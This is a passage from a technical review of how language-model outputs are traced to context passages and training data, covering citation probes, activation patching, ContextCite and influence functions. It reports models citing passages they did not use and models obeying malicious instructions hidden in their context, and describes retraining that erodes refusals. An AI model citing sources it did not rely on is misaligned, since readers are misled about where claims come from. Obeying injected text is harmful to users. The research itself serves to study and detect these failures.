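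One question was who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him, which was one of its five passages. Another passage summarized the plot of a Batman cartoon. After Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to that summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

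A model might sometimes cite the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran a control without them and subtracted:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

The second term is zero by design in the main version of the probe. Deleting the four words restores the original context exactly, and the model always picks its most probable next word, so it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that claim.

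| Dataset | Passages from | Citations that moved | Attributable rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth | Other web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven. Pooling the three datasets gives 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. They can't tell whether the rate on RAGTruth is much lower because of its web text or its longer answers, but a rate from one dataset doesn't describe a model in general. Wallat and colleagues also used Natural Questions, where the two studies' main figures are 57% and 14%. The models differ, but the one-citation rule and the decision to count every rerun probably explain part of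 the gap.

The control mattered most when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. They had selected these passages because the answer cited them, so when they counted any citation of the passage anywhere in the new answer, the control rate was 100%. With the planted words, the rate was 79% to 90%, which without the control would have looked like widespread post-rationalization. On Natural Questions, for instance, the model cited the passage in 58 of 69 cases with the planted words and in all 69 without them. The attributable rate, which subtracts the control rate, was therefore negative on all four datasets, between −10 and −21 points. When they counted only citations on the sentence that supplied the planted words, the rate was 11% to 20%, and the control rate was almost zero. Wallat and colleagues say they looked at citations for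 the planted statement, so this artifact may not affect their 55%.

### Rewarding correct answers

Developers now train many search agents by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards the agent when its final answer matches a reference. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model. If learning to find correct answers also taught a model to cite faithfully, these agents should follow planted words less often than the original Qwen model does.

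None of the three agents clearly improved on the original model. Across four datasets, their rates differed from the original's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points. The only statistically significant difference was for the worse, with a rate of 5.9% for R-Search on RAGTruth compared with 2.9% for the original. This isn't surprising, because an agent receives the full reward for a correct answer even if it attaches the wrong citation.

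The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. That is half the original rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID, and more than the entire original rate of 2.9% on RAGTruth. The results rule out a large improvement, but most of the comparisons could have missed a one-quarter reduction in the rate. Khan and Bhuyan also stopped the agents from searching and gave every model the same five passages, which isn't how the agents were trained to work. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the two models' rates come from different sets of questions.

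Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the probe to training and penalizing a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. Training would then reward at least one aspect of citation, but a model could learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage without changing how it uses its sources.

### What a moved citation proves

The prompt told the models to answer using only the numbered passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as obeying that instruction, since the passage now contains the planted words. They haven't checked by hand how many of the moved citations fit this reading. It seems strained in the Heath Ledger case, because the planted words break off before they name the role.

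Even if the second citation is bad, the first may have been faithful. The model could have taken Ledger's name from the article in both runs and then picked the citation by a separate, cruder method, such as looking for the closest wording. In the first run, the closest wording was in the article it had used, so the citation met all three conditions of Wallat and colleagues' definition. If so, the citation is right only when the passage the model used is also the best match.

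A citation that doesn't change isn't proof of faithfulness either. A model can answer from memory and keep citing the passage that best fits its answer, whatever text is added to the other passages. So the 14% figure measures how often adding four words is enough to change a citation, and it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations.

Word matching also can't be the whole explanation, because the topic of the altered passage mattered. On all four datasets, the planted words worked less often for Qwen when the passage came from an unrelated question (10.8% compared with 14.0% on Natural Questions). The difference was much larger for Command R+.

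### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas and colleagues' false-value test examines the answer instead of the citation. For a question about the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, they changed 1977 to 1952 throughout the passages. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages. When they changed the release year of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model wrote that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967, which is absurd but faithful to the source.

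The share of claims that came from memory rose with model size, from 1.2% for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 13.3% for one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. An early version of the test gave figures about twice as high for some models, because the passages' titles still showed the original value.

These rates also depend on how implausible the false value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The test therefore partly measures how often a model rejects implausible claims, which is desirable behavior. The 14-billion-parameter model often reported the false value and added that the source looked wrong.

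In 220 cases, Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value without any passages. When shown a passage edited to give a different value, it used the edited value in 191 of those cases. This model, at least, usually follows the passage when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. In ordinary use the two mostly agree, and the experiment can't show which one produced the answer in those cases.

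Abbas and colleagues also report that automatic support checkers do no better than chance at spotting claims that a model made from memory. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true for unaltered passages, but in their experiment they had edited the true value out of every passage, so a competent checker should have caught the mismatch each time. The result mostly shows that the small checkers they used were weak.

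### Following the decision to cite inside the model

In activation patching, the experimenter runs a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies the output of one internal component from the first run into the second, and measures how much the model's behavior changes. If the model now behaves as it did in the first run, that component carries information the behavior depends on.

This is how van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each prompt contained a one-sentence document, a question and the start of an answer. In one run the document was relevant, for example "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other it was a sentence of the same form about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it used it. After the answer, the model either opens a bracket to begin a citation or ends the sentence with a period.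 Let *D* be the difference between the scores that the model gives these two options. The effect of a patch from the relevant run into the irrelevant one is

(*D* patched − *D* irrelevant) / (*D* relevant − *D* irrelevant)

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the tendency to cite.

Whether the model cites a source depends on multiple components. Attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, play a large part. Patching in one good head typically recovered 10% to 30% of the effect, while corrupting one particular head in the relevant run removed over 60%. Van Dort and Heuss compare this to a logical AND, which requires every condition to hold.

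One condition for citing seems to be that the document and the question name the same thing. After the first layer processes "Uganda" in the document, a signal reaches "Uganda" in the question. Changing the model's internal state there was enough to switch citing on or off, even though the question's text was the same in both runs.

If the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it, the internal state at the answer word ("Kampala") should be crucial to the citation. Van Dort and Heuss found that it was not among the most decisive drivers. They suggest that a shallow rule determines whether the model cites, in parallel with the process that produces the answer. This would explain why planted words can change a citation without changing the answer. But they didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. They also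 describe signals gathering at the answer word in the later layers, so the state there plays some part in the citation.

The experiment's design may also favor the shallow explanation. The relevant and irrelevant documents have the same form and differ in the names they contain, so the model can tell them apart by matching names. The experiment could hardly reveal a deeper check if the model made one. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a harder test.

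Van Dort and Heuss then strengthened or weakened the components they had found. Multiplying the components' outputs by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations on the simple questions, and multiplying by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On 6,808 questions that require several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. The score missed some answers that named a document in words, such as "from Document 1", but the failure rate is still very high. The single-document prompts only required the model to decide whether to cite, so these components may have little to do with choosing which documents to cite, which is the choice that matters for synthesis.

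These results all come from one small model, and the patching experiments used only questions that share a single template. Larger models, or models trained specifically to cite, may behave differently.

### Legal authorities and verdicts

A legal argument names the statute or precedent that is supposed to govern the decision. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether the verdicts of seven open models (8 to 70 billion parameters) depend on the authority the models name. For human rights cases, they kept the facts the same and changed the treaty article in question. For example, if prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters, a model that considers the article should find a violation of Article 8, on private life, but probably not of Article 3, on torture.

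| Task | What they changed | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European human rights cases and US Supreme Court opinions | The treaty article, or the area of law | 30.0–76.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | The obligation in question | 43.3–50.0% |
| Choosing the holding of a US case | The name of the cited precedent | 0.0–21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. The prompt required them to name an authority, and the question had already mentioned the correct one in every task except the precedent task, so naming it took little more than repetition.

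Two articles can lead to the same verdict on the same facts, so an unchanged verdict may be correct. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the correct verdicts differ, in which a model that tracked the authority perfectly would change its verdict every time. The verdict changed in 21% to 53% of human rights cases, 33% to 67% of Supreme Court cases and 50% to 67% of contracts, depending on the model.

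Ordinary mistakes also lower these figures. Suppose a model always considers the authority but judges each version correctly only 70% of the time, with independent errors. Its verdict changes in 58% of cases, made up of the 49% where it gets both versions right and the 9% where it gets both wrong. On the human rights task, the models' accuracy ranged from 48% to 89%.

But some verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the authority. Rewording the human rights question alone changed 14% to 23% of verdicts. Replacing the article with a placeholder that has no legal standing changed 10% to 52%, and for two of the five models it changed more verdicts than switching to a real article did.

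In the precedent task, Sadhu and colleagues changed only the name of the precedent, to "Doe v. Roe", so the correct holding stayed the same. A model was therefore right to keep its answer, and the low figure shows only that it could answer without the name. With about 30 cases per model and task, the intervals are also wide (14% to 48% for one model's rate of 31%). The audit supports the conclusion that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it, but it doesn't establish how often that dependence is missing.

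### Removing parts of the context

Context ablation tests the influence of the context without using the model's citations. The experimenter deletes parts of the context and measures how much less probable the original statement becomes. Deleting one passage at a time gives the leave-one-out effect of each passage and requires one extra run per passage.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number of runs by deleting many sentences at once. Each run keeps a random half of the sentences, on average. Let *v*ᵢ be 1 if sentence *i* stays and 0 if it goes, and let *f* be the probability of the original statement given what remains. They then fit a linear formula to the results:

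log(*f* / (1 − *f*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

The weight *w*ᵢ is the score of sentence *i*. The fitting method assumes that a statement depends on only a few sentences, so it pushes most weights to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this allows the number of runs to be smaller than the number of sentences. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to find the two of 98 sentences that were mainly responsible.

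ContextCite does well in tests where the experimenter already knows what caused the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context and looked at cases where the model obeyed them. ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source in 85% to 99% of these cases, depending on the model and the attack. It takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the original answer. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out scores, partly by using a smaller model as a stand-in, although smaller stand-ins are less accurate. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are needed to approximate all the leave-one-out scores when the model's behavior is sufficiently stable.

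Deletion can miss a source's influence when a statement follows from an earlier part of the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," where the source states the year of birth. The first sentence stays in place when the method analyzes the second, so deleting the source may have no effect on the age. Many conclusions in a long report depend on its earlier sentences in the same way.

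### Why repeated information confuses deletion tests

Overdetermination is a problem here too, because if two passages state the same fact, deleting either one may not change the answer. Random deletion helps a little, because some runs remove both copies. If one remaining copy is enough to preserve the answer, a plain linear fit gives each of the two copies half of the full effect. With five copies, only one run in 32 would be expected to remove them all, so each copy gets only a sixteenth of the effect, and a method that favors zero weights may drop all five.

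Llama-3-8B may have relied on its training rather than the source when it answered a question about the Australian politician Robert Askin. It had a whole Wikipedia article about him and correctly wrote that he represented the Liberal Party. ContextCite's highest score for any sentence was 0.04, compared with 34.3 for the top sentence in a news summary from the same paper. But the article mentions his party more than once, including in a sentence about "Askin and the Liberals" that scored zero, so the low scores could equally come from repetition.

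*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes one procedure that labels every passage as something the model already knew if no single deletion makes the answer less probable. The same result could occur when several passages are each sufficient to support the answer, so the label is ambiguous.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common repetition is in long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions needed a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as correct. In financial reports the share was about half. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and masked either the marked location or every copy they knew of. The table shows how many answers stayed correct:

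| Model | Marked location masked | All known copies masked | Fact stated only once, location masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

The first two columns cover only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the drop is large for all four. Masking only one location would suggest that most of these answers didn't depend on the document, but many did. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered about half of the questions with every known copy masked, perhaps from memory, by inference from the rest of the document, or from copies nobody had found.

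Masking every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on it. But Yuan and colleagues point out that if locations A and B both state the fact, no combination of masks will show which one the model used. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes giving credit only for information that the rest of the context can't supply. This keeps duplicates from inflating the scores, but it may also deny credit to the passage the model relied on.

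When a system combines ten pages that agree on a claim, readers have good reason to believe the claim and many pages to check it against, but deletion tests are least able to identify which page produced it.

A model's memory of a fact acts like one more copy of it, so deleting the passage that states the fact may not change the answer. Abbas and colleagues tested whether deletion scores can separate claims that came from memory from claims that came from the passages, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Leave-one-out scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tried. They got better results, averaging 0.79, by comparing the model's predictions with and without any passages at the exact position of the disputed number, but more than half of the claims this method flagged were false alarms. It mostly detects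 whether the model knew the fact, and a model that knows a fact may still have taken it from the passages.

A model's internal states might contain more information than its output probabilities. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on those states to tell whether an answer came from the context or from memory. When the model could answer from memory and the context was irrelevant, the classifier attributed 92% of answers to memory, so it wasn't just detecting that a context was present. This case is easy because an irrelevant passage can't supply the answer. Attribution is harder when a relevant passage gives the same answer as the model's memory, such as a passage that names the capital of Germany.

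## How influence functions trace an output to training data, and how well they work

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of a training document requires retraining the model without that document, which isn't necessary for a passage in the context. Doing this for each of OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would take 3.2 billion training runs. Influence functions use calculus to estimate the same effects from a single trained model.

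### From a deleted document to a formula

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss on the training documents as low as possible. A document's gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss on that document rises as the parameter increases. When the average loss is lowest, the documents' gradients sum to zero, because lowering the loss on one document any further would raise it on others.

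Deleting document *z* upsets this balance by *g*<sub>z</sub>/*n*, where *g*<sub>z</sub> is the document's gradient and *n* the number of documents. The parameters then have to move until the remaining gradients cancel again. How far they move depends on the curvature, which is the rate at which the average gradient changes as the parameters change. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of these rates with one row and one column per parameter. A small move Δ changes the average gradient by *H*Δ, and restoring the balance requires a change of *g*<sub>z</sub>/*n*, so

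Δ ≈ (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ *g*<sub>z</sub>

Multiplying by the inverse *H*⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing by the curvature. Now let *g*<sub>q</sub> be the gradient of the loss on the query, meaning the output whose origin one wants to trace. To find how much the move changes the query's loss, multiply the matching entries of *g*<sub>q</sub> and Δ and add them up:

change in query loss ≈ (1/*n*) *g*<sub>q</sub>ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*<sub>z</sub>

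The factor 1/*n* is the same for every document, so researchers usually drop it and call the rest the influence score. In this score, *g*<sub>z</sub> describes how the document pushed on each parameter, *H*⁻¹ converts that push into a change in the parameters, and *g*<sub>q</sub> describes how sensitive the output is to that change. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation.

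With this sign convention, a positive score means the document supported the output, because removing it would raise the query's loss and make the output less probable. Koh and Liang, who brought the method to neural networks in 2017, measured the effect of giving a document more weight instead of removing it, which reverses the sign. Both conventions are still in use.

### The formula with one parameter and with two

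Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, which is its estimate of a temperature. It is trained on 100 readings, and its loss on a reading *x* is ½(θ − *x*)². The total loss is lowest when θ is the average of the readings, say 20. The gradient for a reading is then 20 − *x*, and the curvature is 1. The query is a reading of 24, whose gradient is −4.

| Deleted reading | Its gradient | Score | Estimated change in query loss | Change after retraining |
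| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | −10 | 40 | +0.400 | +0.409 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | −20 | −0.200 | −0.201 |

The estimates are close because one reading in a hundred hardly changes the average. The reading of 20 scores zero even though it went into the average like all the others, just as leaving out a study at the pooled average had no effect.

The Hessian can change which document ranks higher when a model has at least two parameters. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1), document A's is (4, 0) and document B's is (0, 1). If the formula ignored curvature, A would score 4 and B would score 1. If the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, A scores 4/10 = 0.4 and B scores 1/0.5 = 2, so B ranks higher. Removing B changes the second parameter a lot because few other documents depend on it, whereas many depend on the first parameter and keep it near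 its current value when A is removed. This fits Feldman's argument that an accurate model depends most on single examples for rare facts.

### Assumptions that real networks break

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction from there. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neither assumption usually holds, because developers rarely train a network to convergence and its loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions. In the two-parameter example, if the second direction were nearly flat, with a curvature of 0.001, B would score 1,000. If the curvature were −0.5, B would score −2, and a supporting document would look harmful.

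The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number to every curvature. Adding 0.1 to the curvature of 0.001 lowers B's score from 1,000 to about 10, and adding 1 lowers it to about 1, so the score now depends on a number the analyst chose. According to earlier work that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, such fixes also move the score away from the leave-one-out effect it is meant to estimate.

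Even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect would have the same faults as the effect itself. For example, it would assign little influence to a document if the others were enough to produce the same output. The effect also varies with the randomness of training, so retraining twice without the same document can give two different values.

The Hessian is also far too big. The smaller of the two model sizes Sindlinger and colleagues trained has 124.8 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but its Hessian would have about 16 quadrillion entries and take up about 62 petabytes at four bytes each.

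### Approximating the curvature

Gradient similarity, the approximation that requires the least compute, leaves out the Hessian. A document scores highly if its gradient points in the same direction as the query's. In the example above, this would rank A over B.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) stores a simplified version of the Hessian. It first replaces the Hessian with a related matrix, the Fisher information matrix, which never has negative curvature. It then treats each weight matrix separately. For one weight matrix, the gradient at each position in the text is the product of two much shorter lists, the signals coming into the layer and the error signals coming back from its output. If the two are statistically independent, two small tables can replace that weight matrix's part of the Fisher matrix. For a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, that means storing about 10 million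 numbers instead of 5.6 trillion.

The independence assumption isn't quite true. EK-FAC corrects part of the error by making another pass over the training data to remeasure the curvature along the directions K-FAC found. In a comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues, the correction barely changed the rankings.

Random projection reduces the space needed to store a gradient for every document. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. Sindlinger and colleagues kept 4,096 numbers per weight matrix. The analyst computes these short lists once and reuses them for every query. TrackStar, a method designed for the scale of pretraining, estimates the curvature from the shortened gradients.

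### Following the training run

Other methods follow the steps of training instead of assuming a finished, perfectly trained model. The simplest is TracIn. For each step that used the document, it multiplies the learning rate (the size of the step) by the similarity between the document's gradient and the query's gradient at that step, then adds up the results.

TracIn does not account for how later training steps change the document's effect. A more careful version also multiplies the effect by (1 − learning rate × curvature) for each later step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, about 35% of the effect is left after ten more steps and 0.5% after fifty.

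These formulas describe stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts a multiple of the current gradient at every step. Developers almost always train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived the formula for AdamW and tested both the SGD and AdamW versions against retraining. To measure an example's actual effect, they left it out of one training step and repeated the rest of training in the same order. The table gives rank correlations between the estimated and measured effects, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are uncorrelated.

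| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Same | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

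Using the right formula helped in every setting, but the largest relative gain, a sixfold one in the first row, only improved the estimate from useless to poor. The remaining error comes mostly from approximating each training step as linear. It grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps taken after an example is used, and Deng and colleagues found almost perfect rankings for examples used near the end of training. This is discouraging for pretraining, where far more steps follow an early document than in any of these experiments.

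### Removing a grammatical rule and looking for it

A good match with retraining on small models doesn't show that the top-ranked documents in a pretraining corpus are related to the output. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this directly. They picked a property that a model might learn, such as the use of "himself", and removed every sentence they could find with that property from the corpus. They then trained two models from the same initial weights, one on the full corpus and one on the reduced corpus. If only the first model learned the property, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, so a good influence score should rank those sentences near the top.

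The models used the GPT-2 design and learned from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. To test grammar, the researchers compared pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and checked which one the model found more probable. They scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct member of the pair minus its influence on the incorrect one. For queries that only the full model got right, they counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property. These are the results for the largest training set:

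| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, sentences removed | Top ten: gradient similarity | Top ten: TrackStar | Top ten: K-FAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantifiers ("There are few cars", not "all cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negative | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Word order ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
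| Reflexives ("himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four. Many of its apparent misses were still related to the query. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain a reflexive, but a model can learn from it that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. It would help to know how often randomly chosen sentences contain such partial clues, since words like "his" and "not" are very common.

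Sindlinger and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the model, yet it found reflexives with 100% accuracy and tied with K-FAC on word order. The reflexives result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had defined that property by a list of words, and BM25 works by matching words. On the other two properties, it did worse than the best influence method.

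Errors in sorting the sentences add some noise. In a manual check, the word-order filter caught only 62% of the sentences it should have caught, so some of the supposed misses may have been hits. A bigger limitation in practice is that the scores need a matching wrong sentence, which someone tracing a chatbot's paragraph doesn't have. With the correct sentence alone, the rankings hardly changed for quantifiers and word order but got much worse for reflexives and words like "anymore".

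### Removing a fact and looking for it

The same experiment with facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, went less well from the start. For each fact the full model had learned, the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both entities, as well as sentences that mentioned just one, unless that entity was very common. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned 659 facts, and 398 of them remained after the removal. The filters may have missed some phrasings, and the model can sometimes pick the right answer from a list of candidates without having learned the fact. Removing sentences also helped with 158 facts that the full model had got wrong. One reason may be that a model trained on no text about Warsaw can't confuse it with the capital of the Czech Republic.

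That left 261 facts whose source seemed clear. At best, 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities. For a second model, trained on other public texts, the best figure was 35%. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC here. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 66% of the sentences K-FAC picked for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both.

Some of those one-entity sentences may have contributed. A model trained on thousands of mentions of "Paris" will give it a high probability as an answer to many questions about France. But 22% of the top-ranked texts were fragments without a proper verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame a step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight. Even if such a fragment did help cause an answer about Argentina, it would be worthless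 as a citation. Contributive and corroborative attribution can differ in this direction too, since a text can help cause an answer without supporting it.

All these results come from models with at most 356 million parameters and one training run per setting. Larger models may behave differently, and Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which influence scores revealed more abstract connections as models grew.

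### Evidence diluted by repetition and length

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* investigates why such failures happen. In its experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model learned invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value. Only documents written for the experiment could have taught these facts, so the correct documents for each query were known. Methods were scored by recall, the share of the *N* documents stating a fact that a method ranks in its top *N*.

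When each fact appeared in one document, EK-FAC had a recall of 0.70, and TRAK, which uses random projection and a simpler curvature estimate, reached about 0.9. When each fact appeared in fifty differently worded documents, recall fell to 0.45 for EK-FAC and below 0.1 for TRAK. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the query reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. On a second task, where the model had to apply an invented sorting rule to new objects, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32.

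Part of the problem is that only a few words in each document contain the evidence, while the score averages over all of them. The usual loss makes this worse because each word's gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. If the model gives the words that state a fact a probability of 0.99, those words contribute almost nothing, and words it predicts badly dominate the score. Computing the gradients from the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), removes the factor of 1 − *p*.

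In one difficult setting, plain gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. The perfect recall partly reflects how tidy the task is, since BM25 also did well on it throughout. Still, the log-odds correction helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where retraining without the top-ranked documents had up to 4.9 times as much effect as it did without the correction. So at least some of the poor results for facts reflect badly chosen scores and don't prove that the link to the training data is lost.

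### Whether the methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven base models and five fine-tuning datasets. The methods rely on gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity as judged by a separate model, or shared words. Rankings from different types of method had little in common, and this hardly depended on the base model. This suggests that the methods aren't all measuring the same thing with different amounts of error.

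Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was reliably above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for shared words and text similarity. They conclude that methods can agree on pairs of documents even when their full rankings don't correlate.

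That conclusion is hard to accept, because a rank correlation such as Kendall's is itself a count of the pairs on which two rankings agree. The prediction test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so two methods that rank documents in opposite orders would also score 100%. Schoenegger and Roth report high predictability but a negligible average correlation between plain gradients and gradients adjusted for curvature. This suggests that the two methods agree on some queries and rank documents in opposite orders on others, which is much worse than imperfect agreement for anyone who wants to know whether a document helped or hurt.

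When methods disagree, that doesn't show which one is wrong, and a word-matching method doesn't estimate the effect of leaving a document out of training. According to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), an earlier benchmark, DATE-LM, also found that no method was best at every task. The choice of method partly determines which documents get credit, and Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

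### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

An influence score predicts how a model's behavior would change if a training document were removed or given less weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction for fine-tuning data in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, where each example is an instruction with a model answer. They scored the examples by their influence on a behavior and selected the 2.5% predicted to help it most and the 2.5% predicted to harm it most. They then retrained the model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their answers, keeping the data in the same order each time.

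The main behavior they studied was declining to answer unanswerable questions, in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting and doubling had weak, erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. They then repeated the test on the largest model's refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the model's safety score on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests. The score was 84.1% with the data unchanged.

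| Change to the selected examples | Supposedly helpful | Supposedly harmful | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted | 82.5% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Weight doubled | 81.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| Answers rewritten as refusals | 85.9% | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| Answers rewritten to comply | 41.6% | 58.4% | 63.1% |

If the influence scores were right, deleting the helpful examples should have hurt performance most, but deleting random ones hurt slightly more. Doubling the weight of the helpful examples should have improved performance, but it fell. Differences of two or three points may be noise, in which case neither change had a detectable effect.

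Rewriting answers to comply with harmful requests had a huge effect, which was larger for influential examples than for random ones. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that influence scores find the right examples and that deleting those examples is a weak way to use the scores. But rewriting an answer also teaches the model something new, so the result can't confirm that the old answer caused the original behavior. Choosing examples by influence also mattered much less on another test of harmful requests, where the safety score fell from 79.2% to 33.4% when the helpful examples were rewritten and to 34.6% when random ones were.

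Contributive attribution is defined by the effect of removing training data, so the failure of deletion matters more here than the success of rewriting. Overdetermination is a likely explanation for that failure. If thousands of other examples also train a model to refuse, it can still refuse after losing 2.5% of the data. The individual scores could then be roughly right but useless for predicting the effect of a deletion.

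### Scoring a concept instead of a sentence

Critics of influence functions have long complained that the top-ranked documents share generic features with the query rather than the feature of interest. This can happen because the query's loss covers every word of the output, so a document can score highly by making any of those words more probable.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model fine-tuned on a dataset of extreme opinions. When asked how to get revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon on the black market and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech law. When the researchers grouped the influential training examples by topic, ordinary influence functions identified legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

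Their alternative is to trace a concept instead of the words. Researchers can often find a direction **v** in a model's internal states that corresponds to a trait such as malice. The activation of the concept is *f*<sub>v</sub> = **v** · *a*, where *a* is the internal state at some layer as the model processes the query. Concept influence replaces the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of this activation:

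concept score = −(∇*f*<sub>v</sub>)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*<sub>z</sub>

With the minus sign, which the paper's formula omits, documents that support the trait still get positive scores, because a higher activation means more of the trait while a higher loss means less of it. For the revenge answer, the top topics were now slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, and crime.

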